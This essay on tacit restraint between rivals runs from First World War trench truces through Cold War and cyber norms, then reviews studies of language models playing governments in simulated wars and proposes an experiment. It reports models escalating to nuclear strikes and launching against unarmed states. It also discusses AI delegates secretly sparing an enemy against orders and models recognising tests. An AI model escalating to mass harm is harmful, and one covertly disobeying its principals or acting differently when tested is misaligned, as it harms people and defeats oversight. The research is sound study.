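A government could remove much of the difficulty by imposing the limit itself. When the United States banned television advertising for tobacco in 1970, cigarette companies' profits reportedly rose, because the ban freed them from an expensive contest that no company could safely quit on its own. Norway's equipment controls had a similar effect on its cement producers. Rival laboratories in one country can ask their government for such a rule, but no higher government exists to impose one on rival states.

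## Where hostile states have restrained each other without agreement

Rival states have sometimes held back from harming each other without signing anything. George Downs and David Rocke call this tacit bargaining in their 1987 article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. A state bargains tacitly when it tries to change its rival's policy through its own conduct instead of through diplomats. For example, a state at war may leave its chemical weapons unused in the hope that the enemy will do the same.

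Hostile states restrain each other without agreement less often than the theory of repeated games suggests. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work...?*, point out that states often deal with each other repeatedly, yet they have gone through cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, and have seldom disarmed and stayed at peace. The exceptions may still show which conditions help. They can be compared with the pricing experiments, where a rival's moves were visible, small, repeated and easy to answer.

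### Live and let live in the trenches

The most detailed evidence comes from quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers who had orders to kill each other often took care to miss. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. According to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of his book *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, soldiers spent 90 percent of their combat time in small-scale fighting, where they had choices that a large battle did not allow.

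In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod used Ashworth's evidence to argue that the truces were a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player was typically a battalion of about a thousand men, half of them in the front line, 100 to 400 yards from the enemy. In the short run, each side did better by shooting to kill, because casualties weakened the opposing battalion in case a major battle followed. But both sides preferred quiet to a steady exchange of casualties. In most wars, units move on before this shared preference matters, but here the same units faced each other for long periods.

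The restraint often began by accident. Both armies brought up rations after dark, so the line was quiet then, and within a few nights the British ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. In some places heavy rain stopped the fighting, which did not always resume when the weather improved. Early in the war soldiers also arranged truces by shouting or signalling. Their commanders court-martialled several of them and punished whole battalions, and after that the men arranged truces through their actions alone.

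Units fired predictably to signal that they were holding back. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. To show that they could do worse, German snipers shot at one point on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and artillery crews placed a few shells very accurately.

When one side went too far, the other commonly retaliated two or three times over. A British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Axelrod thinks these exchanges usually died out because the side that had started them did not escalate again, and because many shots missed. Suppose a unit answers every harmful shell with three of its own and ignores the rest. If one shell in five does harm, each shell draws an average of 0.6 in reply, and the exchange ends after about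 2.5 shells. If one in two does harm, each draws an average of 1.5, and the exchange keeps growing. An AI delegate with more accurate weapons would therefore have to retaliate more mildly for exchanges to die out.

Battalions swapped places with others behind the lines about every eight days, which might have ended the truces. The pricing programs lost most of their restraint when researchers gave them new partners. The soldiers avoided this by explaining the local understandings to their replacements, sometimes in a single sentence about leaving the enemy alone. An AI delegate could receive a similar briefing, provided its principal wanted that.

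Moves in the trenches were visible, mostly small, frequent and easy to answer, so trench warfare resembled the pricing markets more than most wars do. Researchers disagree, however, about what held the truces together. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, objects that occasional attacks and contained reprisals do not fit the usual account, in which both sides play tit for tat, copying each other's last move. Two sides that strictly followed this rule would either never attack or, after a single mistake, retaliate endlessly. The pattern looks closer to Green and Porter's cartel, which survives false alarms because its punishments are temporary.

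A more basic objection is that soldiers may have gained nothing by shooting. On the political science site Good Authority, Andrew Gelman argues that Axelrod misapplied game theory to the trenches, and notes that Joanne Gowa made this point in a 1986 review. A man who puts his head above the parapet to fire takes a risk, and killing one enemy does little for his own safety. If so, T was below R and the men would have held back without any threat. A reader replying to Gelman's post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod's Evolution of Cooperation* (2010) defended Axelrod, arguing that shooting first would have been better for soldiers in a single encounter and that only repetition changed this.

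The soldiers' demonstrations of marksmanship suggest that they did think the other side needed deterring. But the pressure to shoot may have come mainly from their own officers, who could punish a man for holding his fire. If so, the threat of three grenades in return gave him a reason to disobey.

### Restraint against orders

The high commands of all three armies wanted the truces to stop. They thought quiet sapped morale and only constant attack could win the war. The Allies also expected to win by attrition. Suppose the Allies could lose four million men before giving up and Germany could lose three million. If each side loses 2,000 men a day, Germany gives up first, after about four years. An Allied general who reasoned this way preferred mutual killing to mutual quiet, so the game was Deadlock for him but not for the men in the trenches.

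Generals could see whether men left the trenches when ordered into a large battle, but not whether a rifleman was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids finally ended the system. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to attack the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the defenders. Soldiers could not fake a raid, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties, and the two sides could not swap prisoners or corpses as evidence. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the next attack would come. Headquarters also controlled the size of the retaliation, so the soldiers could no longer let an exchange die out, and the desire to avenge dead friends made matters worse. According to Axelrod, the British command introduced raids to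 show the French that it was doing its share, not to destroy the truces.

The soldiers were delegates who disobeyed their commanders. A faithful AI delegate of the Allied command would have acted on the command's belief in attrition and kept shooting. It would also have lacked the soldiers' strongest reason to stop, because it had no life to lose. The artillery was in a similar position, since it was much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry and had less interest in the truces. Infantrymen therefore gave its forward observers delicacies and asked them not to start trouble.

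Restraint also changed what the soldiers wanted. After a German salvo interrupted one friendly encounter, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes this as evidence that the two sides had begun to care about each other, which made mutual restraint more valuable to them. A delegate with fixed aims would not change like this, and a government that noticed such a change in its delegate would probably treat it as a fault.

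A state would also be more likely to notice, because it can record every order a program gives and every shot it fires, and can compare the program's aim with how accurately it could have fired. A general in 1915 had to introduce raids to get evidence that good. If military systems on both sides did start to hold back against each other despite orders, the states could retrain or replace them. They would have good reason to, since a system that secretly spares the enemy might be hiding other behavior too.

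Sometimes a government wants restraint and its subordinates obstruct it. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in return for a rival's concession, and that a government may find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for a reciprocal one. A faithful delegate could help such a government respond flexibly. But the example of the trenches does not support the hope that delegates would restrain each other when their governments did not want them to.

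### The unwritten rules of the Cold War

During the Cold War, much of the restraint came from the governments themselves. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in *The Long Peace* (1987) that the United States and the Soviet Union came to follow several unwritten rules. They respected each other's spheres of influence, avoided direct combat, kept nuclear weapons as a last resort, tolerated odd but predictable arrangements such as a divided Berlin, and did not try to undermine each other's leaders.

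Reconnaissance satellites are the clearest case. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, RAND analysts recognised in a 1950 report that the United States could not keep such satellites secret for long. They thought a favourable legal and political setting would matter as much as the technology, and they foresaw that the satellites would put Soviet leaders in a dilemma. Soviet diplomats objected to spying from space in the early 1960s but dropped the objection in 1963, when their country had spy satellites of its own. An essay on E-International Relations, following Gaddis, describes the outcome as tacit consent to be watched from above. The two governments banned interference with such monitoring in their 1972 arms treaties, after refraining from it for almost a decade without a treaty.

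This case meets all four conditions. Each side could track the other's satellites, which passed overhead many times a day. Shooting one down would have killed nobody, and the other side could have retaliated in kind. But the threat of retaliation may explain little of this restraint. Oye relays Harrison Wagner's advice that anyone who observes cooperation should first suspect Harmony, a situation in which nobody would gain by defecting. Once both countries relied on satellites to count missiles, each may have preferred a calm, well-informed enemy to a blinded one.

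The rule against direct combat survived a serious violation in Korea, where Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Both governments hid the fighting from their publics. Washington did so because disclosure would have brought demands for a wider war. Soldiers in the trenches of the First World War had also misled their own side, staging a show of aggression for their commanders while signalling peace to the enemy. Monitoring that exposed every violation to everyone could have made restraint in Korea harder to keep up.

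Crises offered far fewer chances to learn by repetition. According to a history reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023), each superpower learned what the other considered vital partly by testing it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders never again tried to place nuclear weapons close to the United States, and Kennedy in return withdrew American missiles from Turkey. The history calls this exchange tacit, but during the crisis Robert Kennedy had privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, so at least part of the exchange rested on a secret promise. There may also be deals that historians have not found behind other apparent cases of tacit restraint.

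The two governments learned the rule from a single episode, the Cuban missile crisis, which could have killed millions. A method of learning that needs many trials would have been useless to them. Written rules did not always work better than unwritten ones. Oye notes that the superpowers disagreed markedly about what counted as defection from the Basic Principles Agreement, the 1972 text that set out their terms of détente.

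The rules also had victims, since Washington did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 or occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968. It is also hard to say how much the rules added to deterrence, because each superpower eventually had a secure second-strike capability that would have made war ruinous even without any understanding about how to compete.

### Agreed competition in cyberspace

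Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2019 that something similar had developed in cyberspace. States break into each other's networks constantly, to steal secrets, influence politics or gain a foothold, but they have mostly avoided causing damage comparable to an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this "agreed competition". They think the agreement is tacit and that states work out its boundaries through continual contact. They therefore supported the American policy of persistent engagement, under which the military confronts hostile hackers in foreign networks every day instead of waiting and threatening to punish an attack.

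Most cyber operations are small and repeated, as the argument requires, but fewer are visible. A victim that cannot attribute an intrusion with confidence cannot easily respond to it. A state that has never seen most of its rival's operations also has little basis for inferring what the rival has tacitly agreed to.

Jason Healey questioned that same year whether constant confrontation would calm the competition, since each side might see the other's operations as aggression and respond with more of its own. In a 2020 article, Healey and Jervis argued that cyber operations can relieve pressure in peacetime because they offer an alternative to force. They argued that the effect may reverse in a crisis, when governments expect war and a surprise attack on networks looks more useful. On this view, the quiet years are weak evidence of what would happen in an acute crisis.

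Events since 2022 fit more than one interpretation. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Germany did not treat this as an armed attack, and the damage there was probably a side effect. What little restraint there was between Russia and Ukraine ended when the war removed the reason for it.

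In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict, since the networks held little worth spying on. The report did not show that the group had used its access to cause damage. This is consistent both with restraint, as a supporter of agreed competition could argue, and with a state saving the access for a major crisis.

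### Arms races and third powers

If rivals hold back because they fear retaliation, arms races between them should sometimes slow down without a treaty. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, looked for this in nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that had not led to war, comparing unilateral gestures, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation. According to Axelrod and Keohane's summary, many of the races were Deadlocks rather than prisoner's dilemmas, and a third power was the most common reason a race ended in cooperation.

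A third power can make restraint easier to sustain by changing the payoffs. Britain, for example, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, while Germany was building its fleet. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose a third state starts to threaten both rivals. Racing each other now leaves both weaker against it, so P falls to −1. Exploiting the other side also weakens a possible ally, so T falls to 4. The required discount factor drops to 0.2. The same changes can end a Deadlock, in which both states prefer racing to mutual restraint. With T = 5, P = 3 and R = 2, no amount of patience sustains restraint. If T falls by 1 and P by 2, restraint becomes possible at a discount factor of two thirds.

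Jervis described a related pattern in the same October 1985 issue of World Politics. Great powers tend to cooperate in a concert after a large war against a state that sought to dominate them all, because they then have more to lose than usual if their coalition breaks up.

A third power that also competes in the race makes restraint harder. *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021) uses a model in which each state that holds back loses 1 and creates a benefit of 2, which all three states share equally. If all three hold back, each gains 1. If only two do, each of them gets 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, still more than the zero each gets when everybody arms. But either of the two could raise its payoff to 2/3 by arming as well. Experiments with people have also found less cooperation in three-player versions of the dilemma than in two-player ones.

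Zagare argues that two states that stay aligned can offer the third terms for joining them. At the Washington conference of 1921, Britain and the United States agreed on a 5:5:3 ratio for large warships, with Japan receiving the smallest share. Japan accepted after the other two let it keep the new battleship Mutsu and promised not to fortify bases in parts of the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927, the British and Americans could not agree on what equality between their own fleets meant, and the conference failed. However, these states were negotiating, and rival pricing programs have no equivalent of a conference.

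Caution also makes tacit bargaining over arms harder. Downs and Rocke simulated several kinds of rival, including one that always answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Suppose two states are each adding 100 missiles a year, and one of them cuts its increase to 40 and keeps it there. Under the paper's rule, the cautious rival adds 70 the following year, then 55, then about 48. The first state has to hold its increase at 40 while it falls behind. If its intelligence service overestimates the rival's production by 40 percent, the first year's 70 looks like 98, and the rival seems hardly to have responded. Downs and Rocke included such a bias in their simulations and noted that a larger one would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

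In 1985, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States make a conspicuous gesture by temporarily putting half of its nuclear forces out of action. It would send submarines to the Antarctic, mothball bombers and pile 20 metres of earth on missile silos, then give the Soviet Union six weeks to do the same. In the autumn of 1991, President Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither leader waited for a treaty. But the circumstances were unusual for an arms race, because the Soviet Union was close to collapse and both leaders worried about who would control its weapons.

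### What the successes leave out

Tacit restraint could look rarer than it was, because historians can study a truce only if somebody wrote about it. Restraint that worked perfectly may have left nothing to write about, and governments rarely record attacks they never considered. Choosing cases because they ended well has the opposite effect. Downs and colleagues drew on political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight arms races that did not end in war, which includes the one between Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912, even though the two countries were at war in 1914.

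A list of successes also cannot show how often restraint failed under the same conditions. Indian and Pakistani troops face each other for years at a time along the line that divides Kashmir, and their firing is visible, mostly small in scale, repeated and easy to answer. India nevertheless counted more than 5,000 ceasefire violations in 2020. The firing fell sharply after the two armies announced a renewed ceasefire in February 2021, so in this case the soldiers needed an explicit agreement.

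Comparing different restraints between the same enemies avoids part of the problem. Britain and Germany both had poison gas in the Second World War, and although Germany murdered people with gas in its camps, neither country used it against the other's forces or cities. Their restraint in bombing cities broke down. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London, apparently by mistake. British aircraft attacked Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began its main bombing campaign against London. Schelling argued that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a line without discussion, whereas a rule that allows some gas raises questions about how much and where. Limits on bombing raised similar questions, and the side being bombed could not tell a stray bomb from a deliberate one.

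Fear of retaliation probably contributed to the restraint over gas, though doubts about its military value may have mattered too. Germany had developed nerve agents, and one of its leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. They did not, so Germany may have held back partly for fear of a weapon its enemies lacked. An AI delegate with better information would have seen that Germany had the advantage.

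## How language models act in simulated security rivalries

Researchers have begun to study whether an AI delegate would attack if it knew its side had the advantage, by having language models play governments in simulated conflicts. When they act as sellers, some of these models keep prices high instead of undercutting their rivals, which raises the question of whether they would show similar restraint in war.

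### A game that ends with the first attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as the defection. Any attack ended the game. Otherwise it ended after ten rounds, but the models were told only that its length was unknown. Four models played this game and three variations of it 20 times each, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share that ended in war.

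| Version of the game | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: two players, unknown length | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, never started a war in the original game, while GPT-5 avoided war in only one of 20 games. Of the 52 wars in that game, 51 began in the first round, before anyone had done anything hostile. In almost half of the wars, only one side attacked.

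The victim of an attack never had another move, which corresponds to an attack that always succeeds (q = 1) in the earlier model of decisive moves. The game therefore leaves out the retaliation that should sustain tacit collusion, so frequent wars are unsurprising. They are weak evidence of how the same language models would treat a rival that could retaliate.

Attacking can still leave the attacker worse off in this game, because it ends the peace. The instructions do not specify what either side earns afterwards. If payoffs stop, then with the textbook values an attacker gets 5 once, while lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − δ), so restraint is better at any discount factor above 0.4. If the attacker keeps earning 5 in every later period, attacking is better at any discount factor. Sonnet reasoned as if the payoffs stopped, and described an attack as giving up a stream of peaceful rounds for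 a single gain. GPT-5 stressed that attacking would spare it the worst outcome. Part of the difference between the two models may come from how they interpreted the unspecified payoffs.

Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but the models knew this in only one version. Sonnet went to war in all 20 games when it knew the limit and in none when it didn't. Many of the models worked backwards from the last round and concluded that they should attack at once. Friedman and Oprea's human subjects also knew when their one-minute games would end, yet they mostly cooperated. Language models were trained on the textbook version of this backward reasoning and may follow it more literally than people do.

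Allowing messages reduced first-round wars from 51 to 33, even though, as Chupilkin describes the design, neither side could read the other's messages until later rounds. Apparently the prospect of talking led some models to wait. GPT-5 then used the channel to propose that each side announce any attack one round ahead.

Models can be far more cooperative when a defection does not end the game. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with textbook payoffs and could exchange messages. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15. That game differed from Chupilkin's in other ways, such as giving numerical payoffs, so the chance to retaliate after a defection may not explain the higher cooperation.

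### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a much richer conflict. In each game, a model led each of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the superpowers of the early Cold War. The models played 21 games, six between each pair and one between each model and a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Until the game ended, each side could respond to the other's move in the next turn, including by retaliating.

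In 95 percent of the games, at least one side made a move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures may overstate the use of nuclear weapons, because two of the actions above that level are only threats. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made some nuclear moves more severe to imitate accidents.

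Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return to the positions before the crisis, which accounted for 7 percent of choices.

The scoring may explain much of this. Territory passed to the side that chose the harsher action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost ground unless its rival conceded as much. If both sides held back, they kept their armies intact but neither gained territory. Payne compares the turns to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the two sides were competing for territory and had almost no shared gain that they could protect by retaliating.

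Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves. For moves at the level of a limited strike or above, Payne gives 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in an appendix. Payne concludes that deterrence mostly failed. However, this measure counts a threat as a failure even if it stopped the opponent from escalating further. The effect of the threats is also unclear without knowing how often opponents backed down after non-nuclear moves.

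Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when each side finds the other credible. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides rated each other's word highly, yet they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. With one game for each pairing, the safer conclusion is that credibility helps peace only if a player is credible about the right things. Opponents believed that GPT-5.2 would hold back, for example, and took advantage of it.

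Deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. When games ended after 12 to 20 turns and the side with more territory won, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. GPT-5.2 made strike-level moves in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one it explained that "there is no future turn to recover". This fits the usual argument about last rounds, but the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, and their wording may have contributed. In one, players read that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

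GPT-5.2 also illustrated Axelrod's point that good conduct in small incidents reveals little about conduct in a great crisis. In one game, it showed restraint over 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack, but it chose multiple nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

### Single decisions

Nuclear use was much rarer when models advised on one decision at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them crises. They varied the wording and the state asking for advice, and posed each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of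 answers, depending on the model. They chose to use it in less than 2 percent, and Claude never did.

Part of the gap between this and Payne's results arises because a small chance of a strike each turn adds up over a game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model that chose a nuclear strike 2 percent of the time each turn would make at least one in about 27 percent of games. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's tournament. Another difference is that the benchmark had no winner, whereas Payne's scoring rewarded the side that escalated further.

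The models' answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. When the state asking for advice was North Korea, the models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The instability is more troubling for deterrence than the gap, because a state whose rival delegated decisions to such a model could not be sure what would provoke it.

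A small result from Jensen and colleagues is more encouraging for reciprocal restraint. Their arms control questions originally let the models only cooperate or refuse. When they reran a few of these questions and allowed the models to reject both options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which is closer to a trigger strategy than either original option.

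Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. The model's side was losing, level, or already certain to win. A launch would destroy the rival and win the game without risk.

Even when victory was certain without a launch, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run. Gemini Flash 3 launched in 79 percent of runs, Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was winning or level, but launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing.

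Deterrence cannot explain why Opus held back, because its rival could not retaliate. Moral objections may be part of the explanation, although the instructions never mentioned morality. In the English runs where victory was certain, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning contained moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17. Sonnet's launch rate also depended on the language it reasoned in. With the same English text, it launched in 93 percent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese.

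### Calmer instructions

Concern about escalation by language models goes back at least to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each ran eight simulated nations for 14 days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

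In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt a simpler version of this wargame and looked for easy ways to reduce escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each nation's actions from −2 for peaceful moves to 60 for nuclear ones. The average score was 6.37 under the original instructions. When they also asked the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the score fell 57 percent, to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the score by 48 percent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent.

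Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model, and they did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. That omission matters because GPT-5.2 showed more restraint than its rivals in open-ended games and lost to all of them. A government whose model kept losing this way would be tempted to remove the calming instruction. Rivals would also have trouble relying on the instruction, because it is fewer than fifty words long and easy to delete, and outsiders could not see whether it was still in place.

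### Structure, wording and training

Language models may hold back because of the structure of the game, the wording of the scenario or the way their developers trained them. Enough studies have tested GPT-5.2 to allow a rough comparison. One of them, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic stories, each played only once. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice.

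| Study | Situation | Can the other side respond? | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Two sellers setting prices | Yes | Kept prices above the competitive level |
| Payne | Nuclear crisis without a deadline | Yes | Made strike-level moves in 17% of games |
| Payne | Nuclear crisis with a deadline | Not after the last turn | Made strike-level moves in every game |
| Cobben and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemmas played once | No | Held back in 59% of cases |
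| Touchent | Nuclear launch against an unarmed state | No | Launched in every English run |

This is roughly what the theory of repeated games predicts. GPT-5.2 showed restraint when the other side could respond and mostly lost it when the other side could not. One-shot dilemmas are an exception, because GPT-5.2 usually held back in them even though nobody could retaliate. But the studies differed in many other ways. For example, the sellers' instructions prioritized long-run profit, while Touchent's told the model that its leaders expected it to win.

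Comparisons within a single study are safer. Chupilkin changed one feature of the game at a time, and no model moved against the general trend, which is good evidence that the game's structure matters. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found less consistent results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that could end after any round. When the chance of ending was 75 percent, future rounds mattered very little, so defection was the better strategy in theory. Gemini always defected under this condition, while OpenAI's model always cooperated.

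Wording can have an equally large effect. The 15 models that Cobben and colleagues tested showed restraint an average of 47 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas with stories, but defected about 91 percent of the time when given only the payoffs. Realistic descriptions of the consequences made most models more cooperative, whereas Payne's stories may have done the opposite.

Differences in training probably explain why models respond differently to the same text. In the prisoner's dilemmas with stories, Claude 4.5 Opus held back in 98 percent of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people judge helpful and harmless, but admits that outsiders cannot prove it.

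Training does not seem to make each company's models behave consistently, however. Sonnet kept the peace in all of Chupilkin's original games, while Claude Sonnet 4 won Payne's open-ended games by escalating. GPT-5 attacked almost every time in Chupilkin's games, yet GPT-5.2 was the most passive model in Payne's open-ended crises. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between companies and between generations of models.

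In these studies, wording and training affect the models' behavior about as much as structure does. None of the studies isolates the expectation of retaliation as the reason a model held back. Fish and colleagues came closer in their pricing experiment, where they inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war into a model's notes and its prices rose.

### From a simulation to a real delegate

These simulations leave out most of what a government would consider in a crisis, including allies, domestic opposition and private talks. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as direct evidence about states. Payne's 21 games are also too few to support firm statistics, especially when split by model and deadline.

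Some scenarios are dramatic, and a model trained on many thrillers may take this as a cue to escalate. In one of Payne's, for example, defeat means the end of the nation's independence, and the text includes the statement that "all options must be considered". Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly, so the launch rates may reflect how those models play games more than what they would advise in a war. Treating the scenario as a game cannot explain every case of escalation, though, since Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that they were in a simulation. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs that models recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and found them in only 0.34 percent of the reasoning they sampled.

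Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 suggest that results for one version may not hold for the next. A state that had studied its rival's delegate might have to study it again after an update.

There is even less evidence about the instructions a deployed delegate would receive. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is therefore more likely to draft options for an official than to order a strike, at least at first. It would probably work with secret doctrine and intelligence reports, and its developers might have removed its tendency to refuse military questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no way to verify whether an advanced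 model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A copy of the rival's program would help, but the benchmark's unstable answers suggest that a state would have to test it many times, using the rival's real instructions.

### An experiment with and without retaliation

To test whether language models hold back because a rival can retaliate, researchers would have to run the same models in the same game and vary only whether retaliation is possible. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this design. Its models choose between actions called blue and yellow for 100 rounds, against either the same player or changing players. When players change, a model cannot retaliate against one who has moved on. But models in that condition also receive no history of each opponent's conduct, so the two conditions differ in what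 the models know as well as in whether they can retaliate.

A cleaner version could use the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and continue after each round with a probability of 90 percent, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. If only one player defects, there is a probability q that the other loses the ability to choose and must cooperate for the rest of the game. The game is an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma when q = 0, and every one-sided defection is decisive when q = 1. The instructions would state q and otherwise stay the same.

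The extended condition for restraint gives a precise prediction. A successful defector earns 5 in every later round and an unsuccessful one earns 1, so its expected later payoff is 1 + 4q. Restraint is then possible only if

3 ≥ 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (1 + 4q),

which means that q can be no higher than about 0.44. Fear could end restraint sooner, because a disabled victim earns nothing for the rest of the game.

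Researchers could run the game with four models at five values of q, describing it in turn as a price war, an arms race and a choice between colours. Fifty games for each combination would make 3,000 games and about 60,000 choices, less than a sixth of the number of answers in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. They could also force one player to defect once, as in the Calvano experiment, and record whether the other retaliates and later cooperates again.

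Another version would test whether a model holds back because its rival can punish it or because defecting lowers its later earnings. In this version, the victim can never respond, but the rules cut the defector's later earnings to 1 a round. If a model holds back as much here as at q = 0, then foreseeable lower earnings are enough to restrain it, even without a rival that can punish it.

If the models stopped holding back at a q somewhat below or near 0.44 under all three descriptions, the threat of retaliation would be the most likely reason for their restraint. If they held back over prices but attacked in the arms race at the same q, the wording would matter more. If a model held back even at q = 1, its restraint would probably come from training, and its government would have to decide whether it wanted a delegate that spares a defenceless enemy.
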